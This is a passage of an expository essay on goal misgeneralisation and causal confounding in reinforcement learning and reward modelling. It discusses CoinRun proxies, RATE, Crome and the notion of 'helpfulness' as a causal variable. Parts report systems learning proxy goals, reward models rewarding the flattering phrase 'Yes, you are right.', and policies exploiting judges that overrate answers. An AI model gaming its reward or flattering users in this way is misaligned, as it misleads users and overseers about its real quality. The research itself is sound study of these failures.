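where X ⊙ G is the observation with every feature outside the subset set to zero. The second step finds the right subset by experiment. The agent can act with different choices of G while the researchers record its total reward. Alternatively, they can ask the expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. To avoid trying every subset, they assume that each feature makes a separate contribution to the score.

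Acting and recording the reward worked better. In the hopping task and a task where a car must climb a hill, this approach identified the true causes and closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. An existing imitation method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping task. Acting and recording the reward also closed the gap in two of the three Atari games, while asking the expert questions did not help in any of them.

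This is good evidence that experiments can remove confounding when the misleading feature is known to be present. But *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues used simplified environments and added the misleading feature themselves. The method also needs features that separate causes from non-causes. When the researchers mixed the features in the hill-climbing task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with the first kind of experiment and from −140 to −165 with the second.

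Later work intervened at the start of the run instead. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) set the system's starting state and used the results to decide which features to hide from the learner. Their method does not require querying the expert again. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that affects the expert's actions. The starting state is much like the layout of a level, since someone can choose it before the agent acts.

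### When setting the layout is enough

| Experiment | What the researchers set | What stayed the same | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | how often the coin's position was random in training | reward and rules of the game | how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | the share of distinguishing levels, and how training chose among levels | true reward function | return for the goal and for the proxy |
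| de Haan and colleagues | whether the agent saw the previous action, and which features it could use | demonstrations and type of network | reward when the agent acted for itself |

None of these experiments set the goal. In the first two, the reward was for the coin, the cheese or the chests throughout training, so the researchers did not vary the reward parameter either.

Suppose the layout of a level, ℓ, and the agent's behaviour in it, b, determine both the return for the goal, R(ℓ, b), and the return for the proxy, R̃(ℓ, b). An experimenter then only needs to set ℓ and record b to calculate both returns. Setting the goal as well would add nothing, because neither return depends on anything else.

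In a corridor of 20 cells with the wall at cell 20, for example, an engineer can put the coin in each cell in turn. If the agent always behaves the same way in the same layout, 20 runs cover every case. The goal and the proxy require the same behaviour only when the coin is at cell 20. An agent that follows the coin stops in a different cell each time, while one that follows the wall always stops at cell 20. The runs measure how the coin's position affects where the agent stops, and that effect is well defined because both are ordinary variables.

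The minimax regret study tested policies on 122 levels that had the same walls and the same starting point for the mouse, and differed only in where the cheese was. Some policies reached the cheese in most positions but failed in certain others. Researchers can describe such a policy accurately by testing it on different layouts, but the question of whether it learned "the cheese" or "the corner" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

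A coarse description of the layout may also omit details that matter. In Keys and Chests, the researchers classified levels by the number of keys and chests. But if all the keys lie along the shortest route to the chests, the mouse can collect every key without a detour, even when there are more keys than it needs. The counts are therefore only an approximate guide to whether a level separates the two goals. Knowing the exact positions solves this problem, but finding the best return then requires comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection.

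### Proxies that nobody has written down

Calculating R̃ requires someone to have thought of the proxy. Suppose a lamp hangs over the last cell in every training corridor, next to the wall and above the coin, and the agent has learned to stop under the lamp. The engineers score it only for stopping at the coin and stopping at the wall. They test it in corridors of 20 cells, with the wall at cell 20 and the coin in a random cell. The result depends on where the lamp happens to be:

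| Position of the lamp in the tests | Average score for the coin | Average score for the wall | What the engineers would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| over the coin | 1 | 1/20 | it learned the goal |
| next to the wall | 1/20 | 1 | it learned to stop at the wall |
| in a random cell | 1/20 | 1/20 | it is incapable |

All three conclusions are wrong. The first is the most dangerous because the agent passes the test but will fail as soon as the lamp and the coin are in different places. More runs of the same kind would not help. The engineers need to consider the lamp and move it separately from the coin.

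Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly showed that the agent was not following it, but did not show whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the end wall. The two look the same in an ordinary level because the wall stops the agent, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which supports "move right". But the critic estimates future reward during training, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they had thought of both.

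One way to get a longer list of proxies is to ask a language model. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a cheese maze and sample runs by a partly trained agent, and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80 per cent of queries, the model identified the cheese and its location as indistinguishable. They call this "confoundedness", although they describe aliasing between two features of the maze. They did not follow up the other possible flaws the model listed.

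Knowing about the proxy was not always enough to stop the agent from learning it. Nait El Barj and Sautory let the agent run in mazes with the cheese in random places, asked the model which of two runs was better, and trained a new reward function on its answers. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes with this reward function. This improved generalisation for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, but not when the cheese was always exactly in the corner. This is expected, because a penalty for going to an empty corner has no effect if the corner is never empty.

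Regret-based training calculates regret from the true reward alone, so it does not need a list of proxies. If the lamp's position can vary between levels, an agent that follows the lamp will have high regret wherever the lamp and the coin are apart, and training can find those levels even if nobody has identified the lamp as a proxy. But if the lamp is a fixed part of how the coin looks, no choice of levels will separate them. The method also requires the reward to be correct in the unusual levels it finds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this assumption and notes that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

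## Is "be helpful" a variable?

Experimenters could separate the goal from its proxy in CoinRun by moving the coin, but designers who want a language model to "be helpful" have no such object to move. Yet people often discuss helpfulness as if it were an ordinary variable. For example, when a model trained on human ratings gives long-winded answers, they might say that length was confounded with helpfulness in the training data.

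Suppose a user asks an assistant how to stop a tap dripping. "The answer was helpful" could mean at least five things:

| Reading | In this example |
|---|---|
| A rater's score | someone read the answer and gave it 4 out of 5 |
| An attribute of the text | the answer contains relevant, usable instructions |
| A hidden quantity behind the ratings | the answer has some degree of helpfulness, which causes raters to score it as they do |
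| An effect on the user | the user is more likely to stop the drip with the assistant than without it |
| An evaluative judgement | the assistant did what a good assistant should do, which people may dispute |

### A rater's score

A score has its own mechanism, and an engineer can set it by changing a 2 in the database to a 5. As with the reward in the corridor, this would affect what a learner is encouraged to do, but it would not fix the dripping tap.

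If raters give an answer a higher score just because it is longer, then length is a cause of the score. Padding the answers would raise their scores, so no confounding is needed to explain the association. People call this a bias because they think the raters should have been scoring something else, so they mean something else by helpfulness.

Scores can be confounded with features of the answers for a different reason, which is that different people rate different answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a prompt and two candidate answers as a treatment, and the rater's choice between the answers as the outcome. They assume that each rater has a potential choice for every possible pair of answers, although researchers only observe the choice for the pair the rater saw. To infer causal effects from the recorded choices, researchers need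 consistency, the condition at issue in the debate over obesity, and two further assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded affects both which texts a rater sees and which answer they prefer.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring.

Unconfoundedness easily fails when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people would.

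In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main experiment, a variable C records the labeller's objective, which is to judge answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The data come from a public collection in which people judged one set of conversations for helpfulness and another, with very different prompts, for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels to each set for the other objective, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, all three reward models had an accuracy just below 55 per cent on mismatched cases, little better than chance. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched cases, especially for the model trained to discard information about the type of prompt.

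C resembles the reward parameter θ, because an experimenter can set it by telling a labeller what to judge. It can also be a common cause of the prompts and the ratings, so the claim of confounding is well defined. But helpfulness is then a value of the confounder, so "length is confounded with helpfulness" would have to mean something like "people who judge for helpfulness also write prompts that get longer answers", which is not the usual complaint.

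### An attribute of the text

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat helpfulness as an attribute W that an answer either has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0). It depends on the prompt too, since a recipe may be helpful to someone asking about cooking but not to someone asking about history. They want to know how strongly a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, responds to such attributes. Comparing the average rewards of helpful and unhelpful answers would also pick up the effect of anything that tends to accompany helpfulness. They therefore define the effect as

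E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where X is the prompt, R is the reward, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer that differ only in the attribute.

RATE approximates these pairs by prompting the language model GPT-4o to change only the attribute. GPT-4o usually makes other changes too, such as correcting typos, so RATE rewrites the answer twice. If the original is helpful, the first rewrite makes it unhelpful and the second makes it helpful again. Both rewrites have the typos corrected, so comparing them with each other should cancel out the effect of the corrections.

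One test used film reviews and the attribute "starts with a vowel", which a reward model should ignore. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews got a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite started with a consonant, and the second started with a vowel again. Neither had typos, and both got a reward of −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that it has no effect.

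To estimate the effect of helpfulness on reward, Reber and colleagues used samples of 5,148 answers that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. They varied the association between the two attributes from none to perfect. As it grew stronger, the effect estimated by simply comparing average rewards increased, while RATE's rewriting-based estimate stayed nearly constant. Nobody knew the true effect of helpfulness on this reward model, so the test supports RATE's stability more than its accuracy. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison also gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be largely an artefact of the simpler method.

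RATE provably gives correct estimates on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption is doubtful for helpfulness and length. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for relevant instructions and 0.01 points per word. If the rewriter adds 50 words whenever it makes an answer helpful and removes 50 whenever it makes one unhelpful, RATE will estimate the effect of helpfulness as 2.5. That is 0.5 too high if the extra words are padding, but correct if they are part of what makes the answer helpful.

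Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction matters. Asking for a "more helpful" answer leaves the rewriter to decide what that means. Also asking for additional relevant information makes the instruction more precise, but it changes the attribute. On this reading, "length is confounded with helpfulness" is therefore well defined once the instruction is fixed. It means that longer answers account for some of the observed difference in reward between helpful and unhelpful answers, beyond the effect of rewriting for helpfulness. But if the instruction asks for more information, some of the extra length is part of the intervention, and the analysis should not adjust for it.

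Some texts may have no clear value for an attribute. When the rewriter had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues avoid datasets where many texts have this problem. A reply to "thanks, goodbye" may similarly be neither helpful nor unhelpful.

The effects of attributes that usually occur together are also harder to learn. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that every combination of relevant attributes could occur, rather than every combination of texts. They call this requirement "latent positivity". For example, complete answers are rarely concise, so there may be little data on answers that are both. They tested the effect of such correlations with answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness, z₁, and for following instructions, z₂. Preferences in the data came from the reward ¼z₁ + ¾z₂, which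 the reward models did not see.

| Correlation between the attributes in training | Accuracy on similar new data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so this is a realistic problem. More data would help in all four cases, because every combination of attributes still occurs sometimes. If the correlation were perfect, the attributes would be aliased, and more data of the same kind would not help.

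### A hidden quantity behind the ratings

Helpfulness could also be what the ratings measure, rather than the ratings themselves or the text. Psychologists face the same choice with depression. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* discusses a questionnaire with nine items, each scored from 0 to 3, which add up to a severity score. On a "reflective" model, depression is an underlying quantity that causes people's answers to all nine items. On a "formative" model, the items make up the thing being measured, much as LDL and HDL make up total cholesterol.

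Research on reward models usually makes an assumption of the reflective kind. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ converts any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if y's is higher by 1, it is about 73 per cent.

If this hidden reward is a single real cause of the ratings, perhaps someone could set it. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) argues against presuming that a psychological or social measure reflects a single cause. According to the paper, the causally relevant facts behind such a measure almost always have several dimensions, so researchers should formally test whether a single quantity causes the answers. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could explain the correlations between items,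 is not enough.

Helpfulness ratings could easily fail such a test. Suppose raters score answers for accuracy, clarity and completeness. Better assistants tend to do well on all three, so the scores are highly correlated and factor analysis finds one factor, which the researchers name "helpfulness". A fact-checker then corrects the errors in some answers without changing anything else. If the correction worked by raising a single quantity that causes all three scores, the clarity and completeness scores should rise too. If only the accuracy score rises, the fact-checker has changed something other than that quantity, and it matters to users.

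The average of the three scores could still be a useful summary, but setting it would be ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol. Whether a patient takes the right dose of a medicine might depend mainly on the answer's accuracy, while whether they read to the end might depend on its clarity. Raising helpfulness by one point has no single effect on either outcome, because the effect depends on which scores change.

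In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) include a hidden "true reward" in a causal graph. A spurious factor Z, such as length, affects the text of the answer, and a direct arrow from Z to the rater's label represents the rater's bias. They want a reward model that would give an answer the same reward if its length had been different and everything unrelated to length had stayed the same. It is hard to produce a version of an answer at half its length, so instead of rewriting answers, they add a penalty during training when the rewards for answers of different lengths have different distributions.

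In this graph, length is a common cause of the text and the label, so the claim that length confounds them is well defined. But the penalty relies on the graph having no common cause of length and the part of the answer that length does not affect. Suppose difficult questions get longer answers, and people value those answers more because they couldn't have worked them out themselves. An accurate reward model would then give long answers higher rewards on average, and the penalty would discourage this. The method therefore works best when length and helpfulness are not confounded in the strict sense of having a common cause.

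In an experiment on flattery that fits this analysis, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 1,727 examples in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." began the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time and the rejected answer 20 per cent of the time. A reward model that gave 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one would ignore the phrase, but its rewards would average 0.8 for answers with the phrase and 0.2 for answers without it. A penalty that compares all the answers together would wrongly penalise this model as biased. A version that compares preferred answers only with one another, and rejected answers only with one another, would not.

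After training with an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers to 92.67 per cent of test prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this figure to 62.64 per cent and the second to 19.78 per cent. This is strong evidence that the method can remove a known, artificial association, but weaker evidence about helpfulness, because the researchers had decided in advance that the phrase was irrelevant. In a footnote, they define "true" causality as what the user believes to be true.

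*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also tests for length bias. It groups answers to math problems by length and measures how much the average reward differs between the groups. Its reward model was much less sensitive to length than strong alternatives. But smaller differences are clearly better only if long answers are no more likely to be right than short ones.

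### An effect on the user

For the user with the dripping tap, the text matters only because of what it enables them to do. Let A be 1 if a user has the assistant and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if the user stops the drip. Suppose users succeed with probability 0.9 with the assistant and 0.7 without it. The help is then

P(S = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

This is a difference between the results of two interventions, and no single run displays it. If a user has the assistant and stops the drip, the run does not show whether they would have managed alone. Researchers can estimate the help by randomly giving the assistant to some users and not to others, but they still won't know which users it helped. A trial with these success rates fits both of the following populations, for example:

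| Users who | If the assistant harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| succeed either way | 70% | 60% |
| succeed only with the assistant | 20% | 30% |
| succeed only without the assistant | 0% | 10% |
| fail either way | 10% | 0% |

One could reply that a causal model can include both the actual world and the counterfactual one. In what causal modellers call a twin network, the two worlds share the same background conditions U, such as the user's skill and the state of the tap. They differ only in whether the user has the assistant:

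S₁ = f(1, U), S₀ = f(0, U), D = S₁ − S₀.

D is 1 for a user the assistant helps, 0 for a user it makes no difference to, and −1 for a user it harms. D is a node in the model with a definite value for each user, and its average is 0.2.

The reply is right that help can appear in a causal model. But nobody can set D separately from S₁ and S₀, just as nobody could set the goal property G separately from the positions in the corridor. D is also heterogeneous, because different changes can raise it by the same amount. A developer could raise average help from 0.2 to 0.3 by improving the answers, so that the success rate with the assistant rises from 90 to 100 per cent. They could also do it by taking away the repair manual that other users rely on, so that the success rate without the assistant falls from 70 to 60 per cent. The success rate with the assistant would then stay at 90 per cent (assuming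 that people with the assistant don't need the manual), and everyone else would be worse off. Designers who ask for a helpful assistant presumably want only the better answers.

The amount of help also depends on the comparison. Suppose users succeed 90 per cent of the time with the assistant, 70 per cent with a search engine and 40 per cent with no tools. The assistant's help is 0.2 compared with the search engine and 0.5 compared with no tools.

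Help can still be an outcome. To ask whether length is confounded with help, an experimenter has to set only the length. Suppose the assistant writes long answers about difficult repairs, where its help is 0.4, and short answers about easy ones, where its help is 0.1. Difficulty then confounds length and help in the strict sense.

The experimenter still has to say how to change the length. Removing repetition from a 300-word answer may leave it just as helpful, while removing the step about turning off the water could lead to a flood. So on this reading, the claim that length is confounded with helpfulness is well defined once someone has specified both the comparison and a method of changing the length.

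### A judgement that people dispute

A student asks for the solution to a homework problem. One assistant gives the full solution, and another gives a hint that lets the student finish alone. People can agree about the accuracy of both answers and their effects on the student, yet disagree about which assistant was more helpful.

On Dong's analysis, a dispute over what helpfulness includes makes an intervention on it ill-defined, as with race. If only some accounts of helpfulness include whether the student learns something, then "make the answer more helpful" has no agreed effect on the student's exam result.

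Dong adds that the boundaries of social categories may shift over time, and that classifying people can affect how they behave. Something similar could happen with helpfulness. If users come to expect a helpful assistant to finish tasks for them, they may stop asking for explanations, which may make finishing tasks look even more like what users want.

The account of helpfulness also determines whether length could be confounded with it. If being concise is part of being helpful, shortening an answer changes its helpfulness by definition. If only the content counts, length is a separate variable and the two could be confounded.

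In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model to list the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. They assume that the true reward depends only on these "causal" attributes and the question. Their method, Crome, treats all other attributes, such as length or formatting, as spurious and doesn't need a list of them.

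The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one causal attribute at a time, and a reward model learns to score the better version higher. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, this should teach the reward model to ignore differences like length.

In one set of tests, Crome agreed with the preferences in a standard benchmark 87.84 per cent of the time, compared with 81.22 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 82.54 per cent for an earlier method designed to be robust. Most of the gain over the earlier method came from questions about safety and reasoning, where accuracy rose from 74.70 to 87.14 per cent and from 87.27 to 94.39 per cent respectively. With a different type of reward model, accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 69.15 to 65.83 per cent. When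 a weaker language model chose the attributes and wrote the new versions, Crome still reached 85.15 per cent.

These results are good evidence that Crome improves agreement with the benchmark's labels. But the labels are also judgements about quality, so agreement can't show that helpfulness consists of the chosen attributes.

Given Crome's list of attributes, the claim that "length is confounded with helpfulness" is fairly clear. It means that length is associated with the causal attributes for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. But Srivastava and colleagues also say that making an answer clearer may change its length. If clarity is on the list, length is partly an effect of quality, and that part of the association is not confounding. Their theoretical analysis excludes this case by assuming that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones.

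### Does a written definition settle the matter?

Some informal writing on interpretability treats every causal variable as a subjective choice. On this view, causal inference starts only after someone has defined the variables, and its methods cannot show that the definitions are right. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't increase the provider's legal liability" are just different variables. Using an algorithm to choose the variables doesn't remove the subjectivity, because people still choose the data, the algorithm and its assumptions. The best anyone can do is describe helpfulness in plain language, have a language model judge texts by that description, and have people check a sample of the judgements. Researchers should publish the whole procedure so that others can dispute it.

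This is sensible advice for someone who wants to know what a reward model responds to. A written description can give every answer a value, and people who disagree about helpfulness can at least agree on which description an experiment used. But the description doesn't remove heterogeneity, because two answers can meet it equally well and affect users differently. A judge who sees only the text also can't tell whether the tap stopped dripping.

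The proposal is less convincing as an account of the designers' goal. Suppose the description says that a helpful answer is relevant, accurate and complete, and the judge gives full marks to an answer that only a trained plumber can follow. The designers would probably say that the description was wrong and add a requirement for clarity. If the description defined their goal, they would have no reason to change it. They are using it to measure something else, which they may not be able to state fully.

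A defender could say that the designers have just replaced one variable with another and that there is no further fact about what they wanted. That is consistent, but it has the drawback that many apparent cases of goal misgeneralisation would become mistakes in specification. For example, if a system trained on the first description wrote answers only plumbers can follow, it would have learned its goal correctly, and the designers could complain only about their own description.

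Dong makes a similar distinction about a proposal to treat race as something an experimenter could randomly assign to embryos, by genetically engineering them and choosing who raises the child. Dong argues that the experimenter assigns the engineering and the upbringing, not race itself. Likewise, in RATE the experimenter assigns a rewrite by a particular language model under a particular instruction. The effect of that rewrite can be well defined even if people never agree on whether it made the answer more helpful.

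Checking the judge's decisions reduces the gap between the description and the goal, but a small sample can easily miss cases where the two differ. If people would dispute 2 per cent of the judge's decisions, a random sample of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. Training against the judge can also make such cases more common, because a system gains reward from any answer the judge overrates. People therefore need to check the system's answers after training as well as the ones they used to write the description.
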